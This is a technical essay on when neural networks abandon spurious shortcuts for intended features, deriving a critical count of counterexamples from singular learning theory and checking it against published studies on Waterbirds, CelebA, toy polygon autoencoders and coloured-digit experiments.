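Because free energy is a code length, r has a lower bound. Suppose a region of weights can store any m of the n images as exceptions, and every choice is equally easy. Each choice gives a different set of labels, and the probabilities of these sets add up to at most one. With C choices, each has probability at most 1/C, so storing the exceptions takes at least log C nats. When m is much smaller than n, that is about 1 + log(n/m) nats per exception.

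For 240 exceptions among 4,795 images, the floor is about 950 nats, or 4 per exception. The hedging shortcut's total loss on the same data is also about 950 nats, because both numbers measure the information needed to identify the exceptions. A Bayesian learner therefore gains almost nothing by memorising arbitrary exceptions instead of hedging, and its critical count stays the same.

The floor may not apply in two cases. The first is when the exceptions have something in common. If most of the waterbirds on land stood behind a zoo fence, one rule about fences would cover them, and r would be tiny. The second is when training doesn't weigh exceptions against complexity in nats. Gradient descent on a network that can fit every image keeps pushing the loss towards zero, so it doesn't settle on hedged predictions, and which zero-loss solution it reaches depends on the algorithm's biases (towards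 small weights, say). The trade-off between storing an exception and learning a more complicated rule could then be very different from the Bayesian one.

### Exceptions to the intended rule

We have assumed that the bird always gives the right answer, but some birds are hard to see or mislabelled. Let q be the fraction of training images on which the intended feature misleads. A network that uses the bird and still fits every label has to store those q·n images as well. If they cost r nats each, the critical count is

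m* = (Δλ log n + Δc) / r + q·n

The table keeps Δλ = 20 and Δc = 0.

| Training examples | r = 2, q = 0 | r = 0.5, q = 0 | r = 2, q = 1% | r = 0.5, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 276 | 79 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 368 | 192 | 468 |
| 1,000,000 | 138 | 553 | 10,138 | 10,553 |

When the intended feature is perfectly reliable, the threshold depends heavily on how much complexity each memorised image adds. But if the feature fails 1% of the time, the threshold becomes a proportion of the dataset as the dataset grows, as it did with a positive g. The complexity added per image then hardly matters, because both solutions have to memorise exceptions. In the limit, the network uses whichever feature leaves fewer images to memorise.

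### Larger networks and the minority group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) began the study of this competition with *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. An overparameterised network has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They varied the size of their models and trained them on a reweighted loss, in which each group has the same total weight however few examples it contains. For CelebA they used an image network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they took the features of a fixed, pretrained network, passed them through up to 10,000 random projections, and trained only a logistic regression on the result.

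Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, and the networks wide enough to fit every training image went above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best model, with 90 random features, had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the models that fitted every training image had at least 42.4%. The small models also made errors on the training set (12.4% of the worst group on CelebA, 17.7% on Waterbirds). The large models made none there, so what they had learned about the minority images didn't carry over to new ones.

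To see why, Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points. Each point has 100 core coordinates centred on its label (+1 or −1) and 100 spurious coordinates centred on its spurious attribute, which agrees with the label for 90% of the points. The core coordinates are much noisier, with a variance of 100, while the spurious coordinates have a variance of 1. The same pattern appeared. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the data, and the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious coordinates with noise centred on zero, larger models no longer did worse.

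Averaging 100 core coordinates reduces their noise to a standard deviation of 1, so the average has the wrong sign for about 16% of points. The spurious average has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is practically never wrong about the attribute. A model that uses the core feature would therefore have to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 points, while one that uses the shortcut would have to memorise 300. The formula predicts that the shortcut should win, as it did. With equal groups, the shortcut would have 1,500 exceptions, so the core feature should win, and large models did have a lower worst-group error than small ones. The formula predicts a switch at a minority share of about 16%. Both results are consistent with this, but their minority shares of 10% and 50% are too far apart to locate the switch precisely.

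Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models are biased towards storing as few examples as possible. Both features in their simulation are equally easy to compute, so Δλ is about zero and the simulation tests only the q·n term. They leave to future work the case the critical count was derived for, in which the intended feature is reliable but more complex.

The harm from increasing model size also depends on the reweighting. In the synthetic data, each minority point counts nine times as much as a majority point. For a small model that can't memorise, this multiplies the shortcut's penalty by nine. A large model can bring its loss on the same points to zero, so the extra weight adds no penalty. Under ordinary average-loss training, a larger model could do little further harm, because worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds.

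In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many more architectures with ordinary training and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language dataset. Going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer pretrained network cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. The larger pretrained networks may already contain better bird features, which would lower both q and Δλ. Whatever the explanation, it is not safe to generalise that bigger networks memorise more and so rely more on shortcuts.

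Making memorisation harder should restore the effect of reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues tried this by penalising large weights so strongly that even their large models no longer fitted every training example. The reweighted models' worst-group error fell sharply on all three datasets. Models trained on the plain average loss still had high worst-group error, as one would also expect if their few counterexamples added too little to the shortcut's loss.

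### A theorem about memorising

The paper also proves that a model can rely on the shortcut, in a linear setting where "memorising" has an exact meaning. Each example has one core number, one spurious number and N numbers of pure noise. When N is much larger than n, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so placing weight along one example's noise vector changes the prediction for that example and almost no others. The theorem is about the classifier with the shortest weight vector among those that get every training example right by a fixed margin. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this classifier, up to scale, with or without reweighting.

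The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The minority makes up at most one example in 2,001 and has at least 100 members, so the dataset has at least 200,100 examples.
- The core number has a noise variance of at least 1, which gives it the wrong sign at least 16% of the time.
- The spurious number has a noise variance of at most 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the size of the majority. At the smallest allowed dataset, this is a standard deviation of 0.06, small enough that no majority example is likely to stray far from its attribute.
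- The noise features have a total variance of at most n_maj/360,000. If the noise vectors were longer, memorising would be so cheap that the weight on the spurious feature might not pay for itself.

For large enough N, the worst-group error is then at least two thirds with high probability, which is worse than guessing. On the same mix, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter when there are no noise features, the dataset is very large, the core variance is exactly 1, and there is no spurious noise.

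The proof compares the squared length of the weight vector when a classifier uses the shortcut and when it doesn't. A weight of about 1.3 on the spurious number fits the whole majority and adds 1.7 to the squared length. Storing each minority example then adds about 6.8 divided by the total noise variance. A classifier that ignores the spurious number has to store a constant fraction of all n examples, because the core number is so noisy. The squared length therefore grows with the size of the minority for the shortcut, but with the size of the dataset for the intended feature. In the notation used here, this compares m·r with q·n·r, except that r is now a squared length instead of a number of nats.

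The theorem gives no critical count. It covers only minority shares of at most 0.05%, less than 1/300 of the 16% at which the number of stored examples would be equal. The shortcut should win by a wide margin at such a mix, so the theorem does little to locate the point where the shortcut starts to lose.

### Throwing away majority data

A better test is subsampling, which discards images at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds this way, then trained on the ordinary average loss.

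If g = 0, the two-solution formula predicts almost no benefit from subsampling. On CelebA, all the blond men stay in the dataset and only log n changes, falling from 12.0 to 8.6, which lowers the critical count by 28%. On Waterbirds, the formula predicts that subsampling hurts. The subsampled dataset has about 220 images, about 55 per group, so the number of mismatched images falls from about 240 to 110. With Δλ = 20 and δ = 2, the critical count falls only from 85 to 54, which leaves the intended solution with a smaller lead. With a hedging shortcut, the largest complexity gap that the counterexamples can overcome falls from 112 to 28.

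Subsampling helped a great deal. A large network trained on the subsampled CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 50% for ordinary training on all the data. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the best small reweighted network's. On Waterbirds, large models trained on the subsample did about as well as the best small reweighted model, or better.

The formula with a noisy intended feature correctly predicts this. Ignoring complexity, the intended solution wins if q, the fraction of images on which the intended feature misleads, is smaller than the minority's share of the data. Subsampling Waterbirds raises that share from 5% to 50%, so an intended feature with q between 5% and 50% should lose on the full dataset and win on the subsample. The small models' training errors of 12% to 18% on the worst group suggest that q is in this range, though a small model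 may also fail because it lacks capacity.

The version of the theory with a term proportional to n passes this test, but a pure count, in which only Δλ log n offsets the counterexamples, does not. There may still be a complexity gap, but on these two datasets the difficulty of fitting the majority images seems to matter more. The result doesn't show that networks memorise, because the two-solution formula also predicts that discarding ordinary images will help if g is positive, meaning that the shortcut has slightly lower loss on those images.

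Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain the benefit of subsampling without appealing to memorisation. They also study the classifier with the largest margin, whose position depends only on the outermost points of each class. Larger samples from a bell curve reach further out. The largest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A large group therefore skews the boundary, and subsampling restores the symmetry. A uniform distribution has hard edges, so large and small samples reach almost equally far, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling does not help in that case.

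Under both explanations, discarding majority data should do little if the intended feature has no noisy tail. They differ in how fast the harm grows, because the number of images to store grows in proportion to the majority, whereas the outermost point of a bell curve moves only with the square root of log n. Discarding the majority in stages while keeping the minority fixed could distinguish the two explanations.

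### Memorising when the intended feature is reliable

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the case that Sagawa and colleagues left open. In its simulation, the intended feature always agrees with the label but has a small scale, so a model needs a larger weight to use it. The shortcut feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times larger. Without example-specific noise to memorise, the model learned the shortcut first, then moved to the intended feature to fit the exceptions once it had fitted the majority. With such noise added, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions and kept the shortcut, because its training loss was zero and left no gradient to change it.

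Here q is about zero, and the intended feature needs a fixed amount of extra weight, which replaces Δλ log n as its disadvantage. By the same comparison of squared lengths, enough counterexamples should still break the shortcut, and the number needed should grow with the length of the noise vectors. Yet Bayat and colleagues state a theorem with no critical count. As the dataset grows, the network relies on the shortcut whenever it agrees with the label more than 50.1% of the time, provided the number of noise features d is much larger than log n and the shortcut feature is large enough. That condition on d looks too weak. A linear classifier with d weights can store only about 2d random labels, so it can't store all the exceptions once they far outnumber the noise features. The theorem presumably requires d to grow as fast as the number of exceptions, in which case memorising takes less weight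 as the dataset grows, and the critical count rises.

They also designed a training method that uses predictions on held-out images to detect memorising. It raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA and from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds. The method puts more emphasis on images that a second network gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. Most of these are likely to be exceptions, so the gain may come partly from giving exceptions more weight.

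More direct evidence of memorising comes from inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that interfering with a small set of neurons sharply lowers accuracy on the minority group and barely affects the majority. The same networks do well on minority images in training and poorly on new ones, which suggests that these neurons store the training images, though the interference result alone could also mean that they recognise birds. *FairDropout* (2025) finds that flipping the prediction for a minority example takes fewer neurons than for other examples. Removing the neurons that matter most for one minority example also lowers worst-group training accuracy less than removing those for a majority example, as one would expect if each exception had its own small store. Neither result translates into nats, so r remains unmeasured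 in these networks.

A network can memorise exceptions and still learn the intended rule. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, solve a model in which most labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random. A linear classifier can't do well at both the rule and the random labels. Kernel methods, which behave like very wide networks with a fixed hidden layer, can store the random labels and still apply the rule to new inputs with little loss of accuracy. How well they do this depends on the kernel and the strength of regularisation. In experiments with real images, deeper networks that learned their own features reduced the trade-off considerably.

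That model has no shortcut, so it has no critical count to predict. But it supports the assumption that a network can use the intended feature and memorise that feature's exceptions. In the model, r also depends on the architecture and the regularisation as well as the data, so two networks trained on the same images could have different critical counts even if their complexity gaps were equal.

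## Bayesian toy models where the crossover can be computed

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for a few very small networks, but nobody can for an image classifier. Chen and colleagues also sampled the posterior for one of the small networks, so we can compare the predicted crossover with the observed one.

### A network whose solutions are polygons

Their network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues introduced this toy network in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they seem to have room for. Here the input is six numbers (the features), and the bottleneck holds only two. In each training example, one feature, chosen at random, has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

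Each feature has a bias and two weights, and the weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The network encodes an input by multiplying the active feature's arrow by the feature's value. To decode the resulting point, it takes the dot product with each of the six arrows, adds that feature's bias and replaces negative results with zero. Arrows that point in similar directions interfere with each other, so good solutions spread them out evenly and their tips form a regular polygon. A 6-gon has an arrow for every feature. A 5-gon leaves one feature out and always outputs zero for it, so the other five arrows can be further apart.

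The network has 18 weights, and for both polygons λ is half the number of directions in weight space that affect the loss. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions affect it in the 6-gon and λ is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the missing feature's bias can be any negative number and its arrow can move slightly without changing the loss. This leaves 14 directions that affect the loss, so λ is 7.

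Chen and colleagues give the average losses. We can split them by feature, because a feature that the network always reconstructs as zero has an average squared error of 1/3.

| | 5-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| Loss when a stored feature is active | 0.0158 | 0.0482 |
| Loss when the missing feature is active | 0.333 | (none missing) |
| λ | 7 | 8.5 |
| Half the sum of squared weights | 3.62 | 6.38 |

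The last row is what a standard normal prior contributes to each solution's constant. The 6-gon has more and longer arrows, so its constant is 2.75 nats higher. The crossover is therefore where

n × 0.02055 = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n = 601. Without the constant, it would be about 445.

To test this, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets at each sample size. On each dataset they ran a Markov chain sampler, a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. They sorted the visited weights by the number of corners and positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. The formula without the constant already gives the 6-gon about 94% of the posterior at 600 examples, so the constant can't be ignored at this sample size.

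The paper's probability model uses half the squared error, but the losses in the table are not halved. According to the appendix, the sampler uses the halved version, which would put the crossover near 1,300. The switch at 600 to 700 suggests that the code used the full squared error, unless the agreement is a coincidence.

Even on the favourable reading, the theory is not precise enough to justify a prediction of exactly 601. Near the crossover, each additional example adds about 0.018 nats to the 6-gon's advantage, so an error of one nat in the constant moves the crossover by about 55 examples. The constant includes the prior at the best weights but leaves out, among other things, how sharply the loss curves around them. The crossover also depends on chance in which features are active. In 600 examples each feature is active 100 times on average, but the rarest one is typically active only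 about 87 times, and a 5-gon that leaves out that feature saves about 4 nats. Several such effects probably cancelled here but might not in another network.

Predictions for smaller samples are even more fragile. Below about 400 examples, the sampled weights became hard to classify, and Chen and colleagues warn against giving much weight to any match there. For some transitions between simpler polygons, small changes in λ or the constants determine whether a crossover occurs at all.

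### Counterexamples in the polygon model

Chen and colleagues varied the number of examples but kept each feature active in a sixth of them. Their figures also imply a critical count. Here the 5-gon is the shortcut, and the counterexamples are the examples in which the feature it leaves out is active. On a counterexample, the 5-gon's loss is higher than the 6-gon's by δ = 0.285. On every other example it is lower by g = 0.032, because the 5-gon's arrows are less crowded.

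With 1,000 examples, the formula for m* gives 143 counterexamples, or 14.3%. With 10,000 it gives about 1,070, or 10.7%, and as the dataset grows the share approaches 10.2%. If the sixth feature were active in only 5% of the examples, the 5-gon would keep most of the posterior however large the dataset. The threshold here therefore becomes a proportion of the dataset rather than a fixed count, and g comes from an actual network.

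These counts are probably somewhat too high because they are based on a regular 6-gon. When one feature is rare, the network could lower its loss by giving the common features more room. The 5-gon can't lower its loss this way, because its error on its own five features doesn't depend on how often the sixth appears.

The experiment would take little compute. One could fix the dataset at 1,000 examples, vary the number of counterexamples from 50 to 200, and run the same sampler. The formula predicts that the 6-gon's share of the posterior would rise from 10% to 90% over a range of about 14 counterexamples. This would check the critical count more directly than changing the sample size does, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

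Gradient descent did not reproduce the switch from 5-gon to 6-gon. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, a sample size at which the formula puts the odds of the 6-gon over the 5-gon at about 1,700 to 1. Some networks moved from a 4-gon to a 5-gon as the loss fell and the estimated λ rose, but the researchers observed none moving on to a 6-gon. That move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

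### Larger networks and other tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied the same trade-off to transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each input is a series of 16 points (x, y), where y is a linear function of x plus noise, and the network predicts each y from the points before it. The linear function for each series comes from a fixed pool of M functions. A network can memorise the pool and work out which function fits the points so far, or it can use ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear functions, which also works for functions outside the pool.

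Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution than ridge regression, but as the pool grows, this advantage shrinks and there is more to store. Networks trained on pools of up to 128 functions ended up memorising, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With pools of 16 to 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with the pool size M and passed that of ridge regression at around the smallest pool size that produced this temporary approach.

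So the pattern matches the prediction, but Carroll and colleagues don't calculate the sample size at which the switch should happen. They assume that the constants cancel, and each estimate of λ comes from a different network trained on a different pool. Two observations also fit the formula badly. The λ of the memorising networks stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because these networks only approximate the memorising solution. And with large pools the networks kept using ridge regression, although the formula predicts that the solution with the lower loss should eventually win. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. In this task the more general rule is also the simpler one, so more data favours the narrower rule, whereas with a shortcut one hopes that more data will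 favour the general rule.

Murfet and Troiani apply the argument to computer programs. They point out that a program that is wrong on some inputs can hold more of the posterior than a correct one at small to moderate n, if the wrong program fits well on average and has a low λ. They give no numbers, but some can be calculated from the critical count. In their model, a program's output has a small chance of being flipped. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, each wrong answer adds 6.9 nats to the program's loss. With a complexity gap of 20 and 10,000 examples, the wrong program would still hold more of the posterior after 26 wrong answers.

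In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. Studies of grokking compare two solutions that both fit the training data, so the loss gap between them is close to zero. These studies can therefore test whether λ ranks the solutions correctly, but not how many counterexamples it takes to switch from one to the other.

Cullen and colleagues derived exact formulas for networks that add numbers modulo a prime p and whose hidden units square their input. Each hidden unit gives the network 3p − 1 independent ways to change its output, so a solution with K hidden units has λ = K(3p − 1)/2 if it uses all of them and has no special structure. In trained networks, the estimated λ grew linearly with both p and K. So wider networks had a higher λ, even though networks of every width had learned to add. A complexity gap measured in one network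 therefore can't simply be carried over to a wider one.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests a hypothesis from chemistry, that the waiting time before grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and their waiting times followed the predicted trend only weakly. In 60 polygon-type networks, even the direction of the trend depended on how the analysis detected transitions. The weak result is unsurprising because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in free energy between them. Lakkapragada names estimating the barrier as a next step. These results provide little evidence about the posterior's crossover either way, because it doesn't depend on the barrier.

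### λ for a shortcut and for the intended solution

The closest case to a shortcut and an intended solution in the same network comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labels. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent moves through a grid to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first learned to drift up and to the left, then to head for the corner and pick up the cheese on the way if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese.

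At each change the agent's regret (how far its reward falls short of the best possible) dropped sharply and its estimated λ rose. Going to the cheese therefore had a higher λ than going to the corner, as the critical count assumes. But this λ describes how regret, rather than log loss, changes around a solution. Elliott and colleagues had to extend Watanabe's theorem to cover it, and a gap in this λ can't be used directly in a formula for labelled examples.

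The bracket task of Wang and Murfet does have labels, but they estimated λ for its two rules in separate networks and without counterexamples. When the loss gap is zero, a complexity gap of 1 gives the simpler rule posterior odds of roughly n to 1, or about 200,000 to 1 for their dataset of 200,000 strings. Yet networks trained on the same strings did not all learn the same rule. Either the complexity gap was tiny, other terms offset it, or training does not sample from the posterior.

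No published study seems to have estimated λ for both a shortcut and the intended solution and used the difference to predict how many counterexamples would break the shortcut. Outside reinforcement learning, nobody seems to have measured both values in the same network, even without counterexamples.

### Whether λ measures complexity

Until someone makes that measurement, the claim that shortcuts have the lower λ rests mostly on the idea that simple rules leave more of a network unused. Skalse (2023) objects in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not guarantee a link between low λ and simple functions, because λ depends on how a model's weights produce its functions.

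Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials of degree up to four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, the coefficient of x² is a product of three, and so on. Skalse argues that x⁴ has a lower λ than a constant function because more weights can change around it without any effect.

By our count, though, both functions have λ = 5/2 if the data are rich enough to determine the polynomial. Either function then fixes five coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is a single weight or a product (the cross-shaped loss x²y² also had a λ of 1/2). The multiplicity, which affects only the log log n term, even favours the constant.

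The general point still holds, and Murfet agreed in a reply to Skalse that one can build a model in which the simpler function has the higher λ. In Murfet's account, λ measures what it takes to refine an almost correct setting of the weights in a particular model. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, depends only on the function. Skalse called the polynomial example pathological and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks.

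Other cases also show that a lower λ doesn't always mean a smaller program or network. Murfet and Troiani show that error correction in a program limits how high its λ can be, because small errors in reading its code don't change the output, though the correction presumably makes the program longer. Lakkapragada compared two models of a sine wave and found that a wide network that memorised had a lower λ than a compact model that generalised.

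Calculating the critical count requires only the difference in λ between two solutions in a given network, which researchers can estimate. It doesn't require the explanation Skalse asks for, of why neural networks generalise and why some functions are simple for them. Researchers do have to estimate the difference, because a rule that looks simple to a person may have a high λ in that network.

### Whether the formula holds with limited data

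Skalse also objects that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where good generalisation is unsurprising. Murfet lists the relevance of that limit among the open questions. Another commenter expects realistic datasets to be large enough for the geometry to have a visible effect.

The toy models suggest that whether the formula works depends on how large the dataset is compared with λ. The polygon network had about 600 examples and a λ of 7 to 8.5 at its crossover, which is more than 70 examples per unit of λ, and the formula worked there once it included the constant.

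Modular addition is at the other extreme. The formula of Cullen and colleagues gives a λ of about 81,000 for a network that had only 2,809 different sums to learn (p = 53), so λ log n would be about 640,000 nats. Guessing at random among 53 answers loses about 4 nats per sum, or 11,000 in total, so the posterior would put more weight on guessing than on correct addition. The network was trained on squared error, which makes the comparison in nats rough, but a factor of almost 60 is too large for that to change the result. The λ log n formula is not valid with so little data.

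An experiment by Lakkapragada probably shows the same problem in a simpler model. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials with degrees of up to 1,000 to 500 points, with x between −1 and 1 or in a narrower range. For a bowl-shaped minimum, λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, especially for the narrower ranges. This is probably because high powers of x are so close to zero over most of the range that 500 points hardly constrain their coefficients. Lakkapragada instead attributes it to different coefficients giving the same function on a limited range, which can't be the reason because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

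Estimating λ at the actual dataset size helps, but multiplying that estimate by log n can still overstate the complexity penalty. In the sequential picture, the k-th example adds about λ/k nats, where λ should be its value after k examples. If the effective λ grows with k, the earlier examples added less than the final value implies. Suppose the complexity gap grows in proportion to log k and reaches 20 at 10,000 examples. The total penalty is then 92 nats instead of 184, and with δ = 2 and no other terms, the critical count falls from 92 to 46.

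## Image experiments that predict the crossover in advance

Nobody knows the λ of an image classifier, so predicting its crossover requires another measure of complexity. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) measured each feature's complexity by how quickly a network learns it when nothing else in the image is informative, and converted the result into bits. From this they predicted the dataset size at which networks that see all the features together would switch from one feature to another, then trained such networks to test the prediction.

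### Bits for the model and bits for the labels

The prediction rests on a two-part code, in which a sender transmits a model and then the labels encoded with it. For N images and a model p, the total is

total bits = L(p) + N × (average log loss of p, in bits)

where L(p) is the description length of the model itself. On a plot against N, each model gives a straight line that starts at L(p) and has its loss as the slope. The shortcut's line starts low and rises steeply, while the intended solution's line starts higher and rises more slowly. If the intended solution takes C more bits to describe, the lines cross at

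N* = C / (loss gap)

With C = 1,000 bits and a loss gap of half a bit per image, that is 2,000 images.

Watanabe's formula has Δλ log n in place of C. The two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues also contains log n, because their rounding gets finer as the dataset grows. The formula for N* compares two finished models. The length of each model's description doesn't depend on how many labels follow, so the formula has no log n term.

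### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues built their images from EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits. The network has to decide whether a digit is at least five. The intended feature is the digit's shape, and the shortcut is its colour, red or green.

Each image comes from one of two environments. In environment 0, digits labelled "below five" are green and the rest are red; in environment 1, the colours are swapped. If three quarters of the images come from environment 0, a rule that applies environment 0's colour code to every image is right 75% of the time, and the images from environment 1 are the counterexamples.

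The images also contain a more complicated cue, a watermark of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column. Each environment has its own bank of random patterns, so the watermark identifies which colour code applies. A network that has memorised all the patterns can determine the label from the colour without using the digit.

To test the switch from colour to shape, Marty and colleagues drew 25% of the images from environment 1, kept every label correct and left out the watermarks. To test the switch from shape to watermarks, they ran a separate experiment with 50 patterns per environment and the images split equally between the environments, which makes colour useless by itself. They also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so colour and watermark together predict every label, including the flipped ones, while shape is right only 85% of the time.

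### Complexity from a learning curve

To isolate a feature, they shuffled all the others among the images so that only that feature predicted the label. They then trained small networks (two hidden layers of 256 units) from scratch on datasets of increasing size and recorded the loss on new images. They estimated the feature's description length as the area between this learning curve and its final level, which is the excess loss in prequential coding. A feature that takes thousands of images to learn has a larger area than one that takes a few dozen. For the labels' part of the code, they measured the same networks' loss on held-out images from the original mixture.

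A network trained on only a few digits may recognise only rough shapes. It has a shorter description and a higher loss than a fully trained one, so Marty and colleagues include it as a candidate with its own line. For each N, they predict that a trained network will use the same feature as the candidate with the lowest total.

By our calculation, these partly trained candidates bring the logarithm back. Write ℓ(k) for the loss of a network trained on k images. The description length of a network trained on t images is then the sum of ℓ(k) − ℓ(t) for k from 1 to t, and encoding N labels with it takes N·ℓ(t) bits. The total is

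ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(t) + (N − t)·ℓ(t)

As long as the loss falls with more data, this is smallest at t = N, where it equals the sum of the losses up to N. That sum is the sequential code length, and for a Bayesian learner it contains λ log n. So the full method compares nearly the same totals as the free energy formula, except that ordinary training replaces the posterior.

### Predicted and observed switches

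Marty and colleagues tested which feature a trained network relied on by shuffling one feature among the test images and measuring how much accuracy fell. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling one feature begins to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

This criterion slightly favours shape. In the colour experiment, shuffling the colours lowers the accuracy of a network that uses only colour from 75% to 50%, while shuffling the digits lowers the accuracy of one that uses only shape from 100% to 50%. If a network decides some images by shape and the rest by colour, the two drops are equal when shape decides a third of the images. The observed switch therefore comes somewhat before the point where most decisions depend on shape.

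Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise in the features and different numbers of watermarks. Across configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable widens the loss gap, so the switch to shape came earlier, as the formula predicts.

They contradict themselves about the effect of complexity. In the main text, they write that larger watermark banks delay the switch to watermarks, but in a figure caption they write that greater complexity makes the switch come earlier. The formula supports the main text, since a larger C means a larger N*. The caption is probably a slip, because its description of the other panel also ends with the switch coming earlier.

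The single correlation also combines two kinds of switch. If one kind happens at much larger dataset sizes than the other, the correlation could be high even if the method predicted little within each kind. The figure is more informative because it includes the diagonal where predicted and observed sizes are equal, and Marty and colleagues report that the points lie close to it.

Near the predicted dataset size, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theoretical solution switches abruptly. Marty and colleagues suggest that the networks used both features for a while, which their list of candidates does not include. For example, suppose a half-trained network recognises the shape correctly 80% of the time, colour is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The loss is then 0.72 bits per image with shape alone, 0.81 with colour alone, and 0.60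 with the best combination of the two. Over 1,000 images, adding colour to shape saves about 120 bits, which is probably more than it takes to describe a colour rule. A combined model could therefore have the shortest code over a range of dataset sizes around the switch.

### When more data leads away from the intended feature

In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks relied more on the watermarks. More data from the same source made the networks less robust, because a new environment could have new watermarks or a new colour code.

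The same trade-off in the formula explains this. Shape predicts 85% of the labels correctly, so its loss is at least 0.61 bits per image, while the watermark rule's loss can be close to zero. Once N × 0.61 exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the watermark rule, that rule has the shorter code. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can act as regularisation.

They call the range between the two thresholds the robustness window, but their main experiments test each threshold on a different dataset. Suppose one dataset had both, with 25% of the images from environment 1, 15% of the labels flipped, and the watermarks present. The loss gap between colour and shape would then be only 0.20 bits, so networks would switch to shape at about 5.0C images, compared with 1.2C when every label is correct. They would switch to watermarks when the number of images reached about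 1.6 times the extra bits that the watermark rule needs compared with shape. Shape would therefore win at some dataset size only if those extra bits exceeded about 3C. With a simpler watermark, networks would switch directly from colour to watermarks, which are also unreliable.

No training image in these experiments contradicts the watermark rule, so more images of the same kind only add evidence for it. The remedy would be counterexamples, such as images that carry a pattern from the other environment's bank.

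### From dataset sizes to counterexamples

Marty and colleagues report their thresholds as total dataset sizes. The conversion to counterexamples is ours. Let s be the share of counterexamples, and suppose that the intended feature is perfect and the shortcut hedges. The loss gap is then H(s), the entropy from the earlier derivation, now measured in bits. The critical dataset size is C/H(s), and the critical count is

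m* = s·C / H(s)

For C = 1,000 bits this gives:

| Share of counterexamples | Loss gap (bits per image) | Critical dataset size | Critical count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 1,233 | 308 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2,132 | 213 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3,492 | 175 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 7,070 | 141 |

When counterexamples make up 25% of the dataset, about 0.31C of them break the shortcut. At 2%, about 0.14C are enough, but the dataset has to be almost six times as large. As in the earlier derivation, each counterexample counts for more when counterexamples are rarer, because a hedging shortcut's loss on each one is 2 bits at a 25% share and 5.6 bits at 2%.

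For their wider set of experiments, Marty and colleagues list shares of counterexamples up to 20%, in steps of two percentage points. As the share rises from 2% to 20%, the formula predicts that the critical dataset size falls by a factor of five, whereas it would fall by a factor of ten if a fixed number of counterexamples broke the shortcut. Points near the diagonal therefore support a count that depends on the share, provided they are close enough to rule out a twofold error.

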